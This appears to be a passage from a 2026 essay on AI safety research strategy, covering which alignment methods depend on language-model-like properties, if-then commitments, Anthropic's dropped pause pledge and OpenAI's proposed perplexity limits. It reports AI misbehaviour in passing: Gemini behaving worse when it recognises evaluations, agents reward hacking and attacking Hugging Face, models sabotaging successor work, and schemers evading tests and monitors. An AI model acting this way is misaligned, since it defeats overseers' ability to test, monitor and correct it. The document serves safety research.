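Developers object to disclosure mainly because competitors learn from whatever they publish. OpenAI conceded that its loss figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand" but published them because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic defended its redactions by citing a similar concern about competitors. If they are right, disclosure could speed up the progress that safety researchers want time to study.

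Competitors can benefit even from a bare number. Denain and Wu note that a company may save a lot of experimentation just by learning that something is possible. A rival that had given up on larger pretraining runs could see from OpenAI's chart that such runs had started to produce gains again.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of both companies' terms, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains loss figures for Anthropic's models. He argues that they can't be very sensitive, since OpenAI published its own, but OpenAI may have done so despite their sensitivity. A stronger argument is that a loss figure shows how good a model is without showing how the developer made it. Rivals can already learn much about a model's quality by using the finished version, and Brockman had told them in the spring that OpenAI's pretraining research was producing results.

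The objection is more convincing for training recipes, and probably for the compute mix, which would show rivals where a leading company gets its gains. But outsiders can watch for a departure without knowing the recipes. Zvi suggests that at first it would be enough for each company to publish how loss changes between its own models, even if the figures can't be compared across companies. For RL, a developer could show an evaluator the forecast and result of each large run, and the evaluator could publish only whether the result fell within the expected margin. The public would then find out whether gains from scale were still predictable, while competitors would learn very little.

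## Which alignment research depends on which property

When evaluators or developers find that one of the five properties is weakening, how a researcher should respond depends on their research. If models stopped writing readable text, for example, that would seriously disrupt chain-of-thought monitoring but might not affect work on theorems about ideal agents.

### What each kind of research needs

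Researchers who read chains of thought need models to reason in human language. As models do more in a single pass, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks, starting with the easier ones. So researchers would probably lose access to the reasoning on some tasks before the remaining chains of thought became unreadable. The shorter chains of thought in GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes opaque serial depth, a measure that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team developed to estimate the extent of this problem in a new design. It is roughly the number of steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything readable. The team then studied the transparency of DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

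Interpretability researchers often split a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Splitting should work on most systems that learn, because no single task needs everything a system knows. Naming would fail first, since it requires components to match human concepts. Some researchers hope that systems trained on the same world form similar concepts, so that an unfamiliar system's components could be translated into ones known from language models. Whether the concepts would be similar is least certain for a system that learned mainly from reward.

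Some of this research had problems anyway. A Google DeepMind team tried sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for splitting activity into components, on various practical tasks and got mostly negative results. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, partly to probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one kind of internal activity. Training a probe requires labeled examples but not an understanding of what the rest of the network is doing, so researchers could retrain it on a different kind of system.

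Other researchers deliberately build misaligned test models, known as model organisms, to check whether their detection methods work. This work relies on training that generalizes along patterns in human text. In a system that didn't link insecure code to malice, training on such code might produce only a bad coding habit. Researchers could still build test models, but the planted misalignment would no longer resemble the kind that such a system develops by accident, so a method that detected the planted kind might miss the real one.

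Behavioral evaluations are the easiest methods to run on any system, since they need only inputs and outputs. If a system stopped behaving like a language model, the inference from test results to behavior outside the test would fail first. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might not predict anything about a system that generalizes differently. Test awareness already weakens this inference, and models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized an evaluation, because it took the evaluation for a test of strategic skill. Their team now also builds tests from real situations in which a misaligned model would have a chance to sabotage something. They doubt that these tests would catch a very competent schemer but think they may catch early schemers.

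Character training, which tries to give an assistant good traits, depends most heavily on human text. Developers train the model on a limited set of examples or documents that portray the assistant as honest or kind, and rely on it to infer from human writing how such a character would behave in other situations. If that inference failed, the model would still behave well in the situations it was trained on, but the traits wouldn't carry over to new ones. Because the method selects a character the model has already learned, it can't be used on a system that never learned any, although researchers can rerun evaluations on a new kind of system.

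Theory that assumes no particular architecture depends on none of the five properties. Google DeepMind's researchers have proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behavior without assuming the agent is very rational. Such work is weakest in its connection to real systems. A theory of agents with one stable goal describes today's language models badly, and would become more useful if models' goals stopped shifting with context.

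### Whether work on language models would still help

If the first AI that could seize power is not a language model, research on language models could still reduce the danger. Researchers could reuse their methods on the new system (direct transfer), or well-aligned language models could help people train and guard it (indirect transfer). This assumes that the new system is not vastly superhuman and that people can train it to do particular things.

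Many research methods could transfer directly. Tests of dangerous capabilities would need no changes, and neither would Petri, a program in which a language model probes another system for misbehavior. Researchers could put the new system into the same coding environments where language models learned to cheat, and see whether the cheating spreads to other behavior. They could teach it a false fact, or give it a hidden objective and have a second team try to find it. The old results might not hold, but researchers would already know which experiments are worth running, and coding assistants could do much of the work of repeating them.

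How well this works depends on what the new system is like:

- A language model that gained most of its skill by updating a memory while in use might keep all five properties at first, but its behavior could drift after its developers had finished testing it.
- A system that became a capable agent before it learned much about the world would lack the early grasp of human values that language models have.
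- A group of agents that is far more capable than any member could pass every test designed for a single agent.

Indirect transfer matters if language models do much of the work of building their successors. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or steer the successor toward its own goals. A model that isn't scheming could also do harm by claiming too early to have solved an alignment problem, since such claims are hard to check. If people can trust their language models, they can also use them to monitor the successor.

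People who expect a sharp change have a good argument against relying on indirect transfer. If Byrnes is right about an undiscovered algorithm, aligned assistants would have little time to help before the new system surpassed them. Even with more time, their help would not stop a company from scaling up a profitable but dangerous system before the safety work was finished.

One objection that doesn't depend on speed is that aligning language models makes only the first powerful AIs safe. Unless those AIs help people set lasting limits on what developers may build, someone will eventually build a system without the properties that made language models relatively easy to align. This objection is hard to answer because it holds even if every language model is perfectly aligned. Better-aligned assistants may also be more useful for building the next kind of system, though alignment research carries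 a similar risk whatever comes next.

Direct transfer can fail because the new system may generalize differently. Repeated experiments would then give real results that are a poor guide to how the system behaves in use. The system may also be better at recognizing tests.

Developers may never face a clear choice between a language model and something else. In a transformer, each layer adds to a running state that passes through the whole network, which makes it easy to insert new kinds of layers. Developers could add some, find that they work, and gradually remove the old ones, with no clear date when the system stops being a transformer. Researchers would have time to recheck their methods along the way, but they would have to keep checking because, as Ruthenis warned, everyone may go on calling the result a language model.

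If advanced AI stops behaving like a language model, the tools and experimental designs from language-model research are likely to transfer, but findings about how language models behave are less likely to. Work on language models would therefore probably keep some value. Whether it is the best use of a researcher's time depends on what else they could do.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. Two are directly relevant to a departure from language-model-like behavior. The company assumes that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. It also assumes that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, an assumption it calls approximate continuity.

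Its definition of the current paradigm is much broader than language models. It covers approaches that scale up compute and data, use learning and search to turn them into abilities, and find more efficient algorithms. One of its examples is DeepMind's 2016 program that mastered Go through reinforcement learning and search. The system that Ineffable Intelligence plans to build would probably fit too, although it would clearly depart from language-model-like behavior. The company's examples of systems that would break the assumption are one that hardly learns at all and a digital copy of a human mind.

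Google DeepMind's assumption could therefore hold even if AI systems lost all five properties, and some of its plan would still work. For example, amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge AI outputs, perhaps by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The system must be able to criticize answers in terms people understand, but its private reasoning could be unreadable. The company's work on readable reasoning would be less likely to survive.

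The company considered two ways in which the current paradigm could end:

| What happens | What Google DeepMind expects for its plan |
|---|---|
| Progress slows to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause severe harm | Much of the research loses its relevance, but so does the danger |
| A new paradigm replaces the current one | Many of the plans no longer fit, and the company will have to "fundamentally reconsider our approach" |

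In the worse case, the company commits to rethinking its plan but names no fallback. It thinks the current methods are unlikely to be replaced, because companies have invested heavily in them and no mature alternative exists. It concedes that these reasons are not decisive and that rising costs give developers a reason to look for cheaper methods. It also recommends some longer-term research that could help, including agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason) and formal methods.

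The company is more specific about approximate continuity. It can tolerate sudden gains in ability if they are rare, limited to a narrow skill, and don't take the model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. Less predictable progress would require wider safety margins, and at some point adequate protection would become impractical. As evidence of continuity, the company cites a study that used runs with a twentieth of the compute to predict models' average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point.

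This assumption is about inputs such as compute and research effort, not time. The bend in OpenAI's loss record and the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic don't violate it if those inputs grew enough to explain them. Google DeepMind expected that AI might speed up AI research. A large training run with results far from its forecast would be much better evidence against the assumption.

Goal drift, a risk that Google DeepMind did not directly address in 2025, now deserves another look. In goal drift, a model learns so much while working that its goals change and its safety training may stop applying. Google DeepMind postponed the problem because it judged that models were still far too weak at learning new things on the spot, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It also said that researchers should keep monitoring this ability. The ARC Prize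 Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original version. ARC-AGI therefore no longer supports the decision to postpone the problem, though the score doesn't show that goal drift has become likely, because solving a small puzzle is far from revising one's whole picture of the world. Shah and Farquhar's 2026 review lists no project aimed directly at goal drift, though the team is developing tests of how goal-directed models are.

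In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind still called the paper the best account of their overall vision, but their team now relies more on the resemblance between current and future systems. It used to avoid work on the immediate problems of Gemini models, partly because these seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the AIs that will substantially speed up AI research for alignment progress to carry over. This is a reasonable bet over the planning horizon of three months to five years that Shah gives in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, since the next few generations of models are the most likely to resemble today's.

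The team is also preparing to lose readable reasoning. It would then rely on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI on the assumption that it may be misaligned. Many control measures, such as limiting which files an agent can open, would work on any program. In a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's new policy forum, Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan called the decline in GPT-6 Astra's transparency worrying. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they think developers can keep building stronger models if they design them to stay transparent, but competition weakens the incentive to do so and regulation could help.

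### Which indicators should move which researchers

| Kind of research | Indicators that should change its plans | Indicators that matter little to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading chains of thought | Models gain less from writing, or a plain-English rewrite of their reasoning lowers their accuracy | Faster benchmark trends |
| Interpreting internal representations | Swapping word-linked patterns no longer changes a model's answers | Shorter chains of thought, which make this work more urgent but no less feasible |
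| Building misaligned test models | Narrow training stops spreading along human associations | A bend in pretraining loss |
| Behavioral evaluation | Test awareness rises, or test results stop predicting behavior in use | Odd wording in the chain of thought |
| Character training | Inoculation prompting or persona features stop working as RL increases | Shorter chains of thought |
| AI control | Large runs land far above their forecasts, so that safeguards arrive too late | Changes in how trained traits generalize |
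| Theory of agents | A system pursues the same aim under every role, which makes the theory more relevant | Nearly all the others |

Researchers who read chains of thought have the most reason to act now, because part of the change that would undermine their work has already appeared in GPT-6 Astra. They are also among the best informed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards, as Korbak noted in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Researchers who do character training have less information. The published evidence still favors their assumption, but developers would have to run the experiments that could show it failing at a frontier scale of RL.

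The compute mix would be only indirectly relevant to character training and model organisms. A larger share of RL is a reason to repeat the experiments on generalization, and any change to the research should depend on their results. Pretraining loss is even less relevant, because a steeper fall would not invalidate any method in the table.

Some people also rely on these properties to judge the overall danger. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes becoming more optimistic over about five years, primarily because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and includes a guess that the field has done 10% to 20% of the necessary work. Someone with that view should become less optimistic if any of the properties supporting it disappears, even if their own research is unaffected.

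## How to commit in advance to changing a research agenda

Researchers can know which indicator would undermine their work and still do nothing when it appears. Signs of a departure would probably arrive gradually, across several models and years, and each would have an innocent explanation, so someone who judged them one at a time could reasonably dismiss them all. For example, more compute can bend a loss curve, a penalty on length can make reasoning terse, and a faulty reward can cause a strange incident.

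Career incentives make it harder to change a research agenda. A researcher who has spent five years learning to read chains of thought has papers, students and a reputation that depend on the subject, and grants usually pay for a particular project. Researchers do sometimes give up a method without having promised to, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when sparse autoencoders gave mostly negative results. But that team had run the tests itself, and evidence that AI is departing from language-model-like behavior will often be more ambiguous and come from outside the team that has to change course.

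Committing in advance means stating, before the evidence arrives, which observation will trigger which change of plan. This lets people argue about what a sign would mean before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

### Preregistration and if-then commitments

Scientists have a similar problem when they choose how to analyze data they have already seen. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Many researchers therefore preregister their studies by publishing the hypothesis and the method of analysis before they collect the data. They can still change the plan later, but readers will see that they did.

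In AI safety, the closest equivalent is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. His main example is the ability to advise a novice on how to build a chemical or biological weapon. He credits an earlier paper with the term, and the publication *Transformer* also names the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government among the approach's pioneers.

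People who disagree about whether or when AI will develop a dangerous ability can still make the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the ability next year thinks the commitment will soon matter, and someone who never expects it thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. Similarly, Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how likely a sudden departure from language-model-like behavior is, but they could still agree on what would count as evidence of one.

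Karnofsky also recommends a buffer. Testing directly whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help is too dangerous, so developers use easier tests and act when a model gets close. Researchers could use early indicators in the same way, with a small response to an ambiguous sign and a larger one to a clear sign.

He warns that if-then commitments suit some risks badly. When harm builds up through many small incidents, it may work better to notice the trend and react. A gradual departure from language-model-like behavior would look a lot like that, so a research commitment needs regular review dates as well as a threshold.

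### The parts of a commitment

A usable commitment has six parts:

- The indicator is the quantity or event that the team will watch.
- The data source is where the figure will come from. It has to be one that the team can actually get.
- The threshold is the value that triggers a response, along with the method for calculating it.
- The date of review makes the team look even if nothing dramatic has happened.
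- The action is the change of plan, described precisely enough that an outsider could check whether it happened.
- The person responsible decides whether the indicator has crossed the threshold.

A hypothetical team of six researchers who build monitors that read chains of thought could measure the readable share, described earlier. This is the fraction of a model's accuracy gain from writing out its reasoning that remains after another model rewrites that reasoning in plain English.

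| Part | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The readable share, and developers' own monitorability scores |
| Data source | The team's tests of the strongest open-weight reasoning models on 500 hard problems that it chooses now, and the system cards of closed models |
| Threshold | Mild: a developer reports that a new frontier model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Serious: the readable share is below 80% in models from two developers |
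| Date of review | 1 March and 1 September each year, and within a month of any mild sign |
| Action | Mild: one researcher spends a month looking for the cause. Serious: the team starts no new project that needs readable text, and within three months three of the six members move to probes and AI control |
| Person responsible | A researcher from another group judges whether a threshold has been crossed. The team's leader carries out the action and publishes the judgment either way |

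The 80% threshold allows for noise. In the earlier example, today's model has a readable share of 95%. With 500 problems, the sampling error on that share is about 4 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be more than three times the error. The team requires models from two developers because one company's unusual reward could make its model's reasoning hard to follow.

One weakness of this plan is that the team can run its main test only on open models, which usually lag behind the frontier. A researcher employed by a developer could run the same test on every internal model and would know much sooner.

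GPT-6 Astra would have crossed the mild threshold in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher assigned to investigate would have found that most of the gap came from shorter reasoning. A sensible response would have been to move the team's tests to harder tasks, on which Astra still has to write out its reasoning. The team would have had no reason yet to reassign half its members.

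### How much one sign should change an opinion

To decide how strongly to react, a team needs an estimate of how likely a departure is before the sign appears, and how much likelier the sign is if a departure is under way. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign under a departure ÷ chance of the sign otherwise)

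Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a departure is under way, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Seeing a sign that is three times as likely if a departure is under way as if none is raises the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, about 43%. The researcher should now take a departure seriously, but still think it somewhat more likely that none is under way.

A missing sign is also evidence. If the sign would appear 60% of the time under a departure and 20% of the time otherwise, its absence halves the odds of a departure, so the probability falls from 20% to 11%.

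The more indicators a team watches, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose a team follows ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year without a departure. The chance of at least one false alarm in such a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Over five such years it is 92%, so a team that changed its plans at every alarm would very likely change them at least once for no reason.

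The solution is to also count the indicators that gave no alarm. In the table below, each indicator has a 15% chance of giving an alarm in a year if a departure is under way and a 5% chance otherwise, so each alarm is three times as likely under a departure. The starting probability of a departure is again 20%.

| Alarms among ten indicators in one year | Chance of this if there is no departure | Probability of a departure afterwards |
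|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% |
| 1 | 32% | 22% |
| 2 | 7% | 48% |
| 3 | 1% | 76% |

If only one of ten indicators gives an alarm, the estimate hardly changes, because the lack of alarms from the other nine offsets it. The 43% figure applies to someone who chose a single indicator in advance and watched only that one. The same alarm is much weaker evidence when someone watches ten indicators and reports the one that gave it.

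These numbers depend on the indicators being independent, and many of them aren't. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both reflect progress in coding, so one cause can change both, and indicators that share a cause provide little more evidence than one alone. A commitment should therefore require agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as a training record that didn't match its forecast and an experiment in which the effects of narrow training no longer spread along human associations.

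The action should depend on the probability. An action is worth taking when the probability of a departure multiplied by what the action would save is greater than its cost. For the team of six, with made-up costs in person-months, the calculation might look like this:

| Action | Cost | Saving if a departure is under way | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher investigates for a month | 1 | 12 | 8% |
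| The team starts no new projects that need readable text | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Three of the six move to other methods | 18 | 30 | 60% |

With these costs, one alarm out of ten justifies an investigation, two justify a freeze on new projects, and three justify moving people. A single very strong sign can justify the same response as several weak ones. For example, if a readable share below 80% in two developers' models were 15 times as likely with a departure as without one, seeing it would raise the probability of a departure from 20% to 79%. That ratio is plausible, because a large fall in the readable share is almost a departure by definition.

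The probabilities in such calculations are guesses. Writing them down is still useful because colleagues can then dispute a particular number, and the team can't quietly decide after an alarm that the sign was never informative.

### Reasoning models as a test case

The arrival of reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, is the best recent change on which to test the method. If researchers had been watching for a departure at the time, some of their indicators would have signaled one.

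| Indicator | Alarm? | Evidence | When outsiders could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | No | OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | November 2026 |
| RL curves | No | In OpenAI's own chart, o1's exam score rose steadily with RL compute | September 2024 |
| Benchmark trend | Yes | Reasoning models rose above the old trend and gained 14 points a year instead of 6 | About spring 2025 |
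| Compute mix | Yes | RL matched pretraining in Grok 4, by xAI's account | July 2025 |
| Generalization | No | RL-trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve | During 2025 |
| Readable reasoning | No | Five reasoning models scored at least 97% for legibility | During 2025 |
| Stable goals | No | Longer reasoning made models' errors less consistent | Early 2026 |

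The date for the benchmark trend is an estimate. The first reasoning models led by 4.7 points, roughly the edge of the normal scatter, so a single model would have been weak evidence. The gap then grew by about 8 points a year and would have reached 8.7 points by March 2025. Epoch published its analysis later.

If each indicator were as informative as those in the earlier example, two alarms out of seven would raise a 20% probability to 56%. That is too high because both alarms had the same cause, the growth of RL. Counting them as one alarm out of six gives 30%. The rule about different kinds of evidence would also have prevented a drastic response, because the results of every behavioral test were still typical of a language model.

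Abandoning language models in 2025 would have been a mistake. Reasoning models remained the most capable systems for at least the next two years. Researchers who had switched to agents trained without any human text would have been studying systems that still hadn't reached the frontier in late 2026.

Ignoring the alarms would also have been a mistake. The growth of RL made reward hacking a central problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were chasing reward on a benchmark. The growth of RL also gave people who study chains of thought far more to work with. The best response in 2025 would have been to keep working on language models and repeat the important experiments on models with a lot of RL. Researchers following a commitment with graded actions would have done this at 30%.

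Hindsight makes this test easier than it should be, because nobody in 2022 wrote down the seven indicators in the table. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* has the same problem. It proposes that people act as if they had written commitments years ago. Its imagined list from 2020 calls for a pause if an AI behaves deceptively, escapes containment in a toy example or shows some ability to act as an agent. Since AI has now done or nearly done all of these, the essay concludes that companies should pause. But anyone who writes such a list today already knows which events happened, and can't show that people in 2020 would have chosen the same ones. The o1 case shows that the method can give a reasonable answer, but it is weak evidence that researchers would have picked the right indicators in advance.

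### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the longest-running commitment of this kind in AI. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The policy tied the level of protection a model needed to how dangerous its abilities were. Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which most readers took as a promise to pause if necessary.

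Part of this worked. Anthropic turned on its third level of protection in May 2025, including classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that January and later led the rewrite of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the policy or something very like it. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to put it off.

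Anthropic dropped the pause pledge on 24 February 2026 and gave ambiguous thresholds as one reason (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

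Another reason was that the next level's requirements were hard to meet. Anthropic would have had to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in about two years without pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued.

Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, because under the pledge, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account shows how a heavy penalty for raising an alarm can discourage people from doing so.

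Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, grades its own progress, and reports every three to six months on the risk from its models. It lists the stricter protections as recommendations for the whole industry.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider safety commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to prefer an honest change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. The original allowed weaker protections only in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They wish Anthropic had added modest, unconditional promises,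 such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

The criticism is fair where Anthropic let people believe that its promise was firmer than it was. But the pledge would probably have failed anyway, since it required one company to accept a huge loss for a benefit that depended on its rivals. A research team that moves from chains of thought to probes needs no escape clause about competitors, because no rival gains an advantage by continuing to read chains of thought. The team does face the same pressure to deny an alarm, which is a good reason to keep the first responses easy to carry out and to let someone outside the team judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

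### Pachocki's proposed limits

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Jakub Pachocki proposed an industry-wide commitment in the post that contained OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to become more aware of tests.

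The proposal is incomplete as a commitment because it has an indicator and an action but no agreed threshold. Pachocki gave the range of 0.68 to 0.70 only as the point where he expects new abilities. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the post doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Some of these gaps are understandable in a first proposal, but there may be little time to fill them. The Free Press Journal reported that Pachocki thinks AI could cause an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

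Sam Altman endorsed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to develop shared safety standards. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Zvi recorded that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, preferred it to a limit on compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. At the time of the proposal, The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the limits.

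David Manheim objected that per-token figures would be unfair because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit than equally good models from OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for this isn't hard. They are probably right about the correction, since measuring loss per byte would remove the difference.

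Zach Stein-Perlman raised more serious problems in a comment on the same post. He thinks a developer could easily raise its perplexity score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining would also leave post-training unrestricted. He would rather cap compute or delay deployment, and he doubts anyone knows how to show it is safe to resume. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining isn't enough on its own. He would start with a full stop to training until developers agree on rules.

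The history of reasoning models supports the point about post-training. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have been exceeded at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", and at least one of them should cover RL.

### Unforeseen signs, shifting thresholds and hedging

The decisive sign may be one that nobody listed, especially if Byrnes is right about an undiscovered algorithm. Karnofsky concedes that today's commitments might look irrelevant later, but argues that many different dangers call for the same protections. A similar argument applies to research. Probes, behavioral tests and AI control would be useful under several kinds of departure, so a team that builds them is partly prepared for signs it didn't foresee.

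A team can also watch for surprises it did not specifically anticipate. At each review, its members could write down 20 forecasts about the next generation of models, each with a range they think is 90% likely to contain the result. About two results should fall outside their ranges. Five or more would do so by chance only about 4% of the time, so that many misses would suggest a problem with the team's understanding of AI, even if nobody had predicted what the problem would be. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and several forecasts about one model can fail together, so the team should first measure how often it misses in ordinary periods.

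Thresholds can also change after they are set. Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and another for a model that dramatically sped up progress. In February 2026 it replaced both with a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them published within five months of 2026. People can also disagree about what earlier statements meant. Readers commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about whether Karnofsky's 2024 essay had implied that a company should pause alone.

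Numerical thresholds help, but only if the commitment also fixes how to calculate the number. Otherwise people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, as they have with Anthropic's own threshold. A small research team could prevent most abuse by letting anyone propose a new threshold, applying it only after the next review, and publishing the result under the old threshold as well. This would still allow the changes Karnofsky defends, since a threshold written two years ago can be a bad one.

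Hedging is the best alternative to an advance commitment. Instead of waiting for a sign and then switching, a field can spread its researchers over several agendas from the start. Suppose there are two agendas, one useful only if AI stays language-model-like and the other useful only if it doesn't, and that progress on each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. The share of people who should work on the second agenda is then:

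share ÷ (1 − share) = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

Here *p* is the probability of a departure. When *p* is 20%, the best share of people to move off the current agenda is 6%. At 43% it is 36%, and at 76% it is 91%. At 43%, keeping everyone on the current agenda would yield only about 80% of the expected progress of the best split. The real advantage of splitting is smaller, because much of the work on language models would still be useful after a departure.

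A field that hedges across agendas still needs commitments, because the best division of effort changes with the evidence and someone has to move the people. Without a plan, the shares would tend to stay where existing grants and careers had put them. Funders are in the best position to commit to changing the shares, since they can redirect new money without asking anyone to abandon a project halfway. An individual researcher can't usefully work on many agendas at once, but can choose a threshold for switching and publish it. If some researchers plan to switch at a probability of 30% and others at 70%, the field will shift gradually even though each person switches only once.
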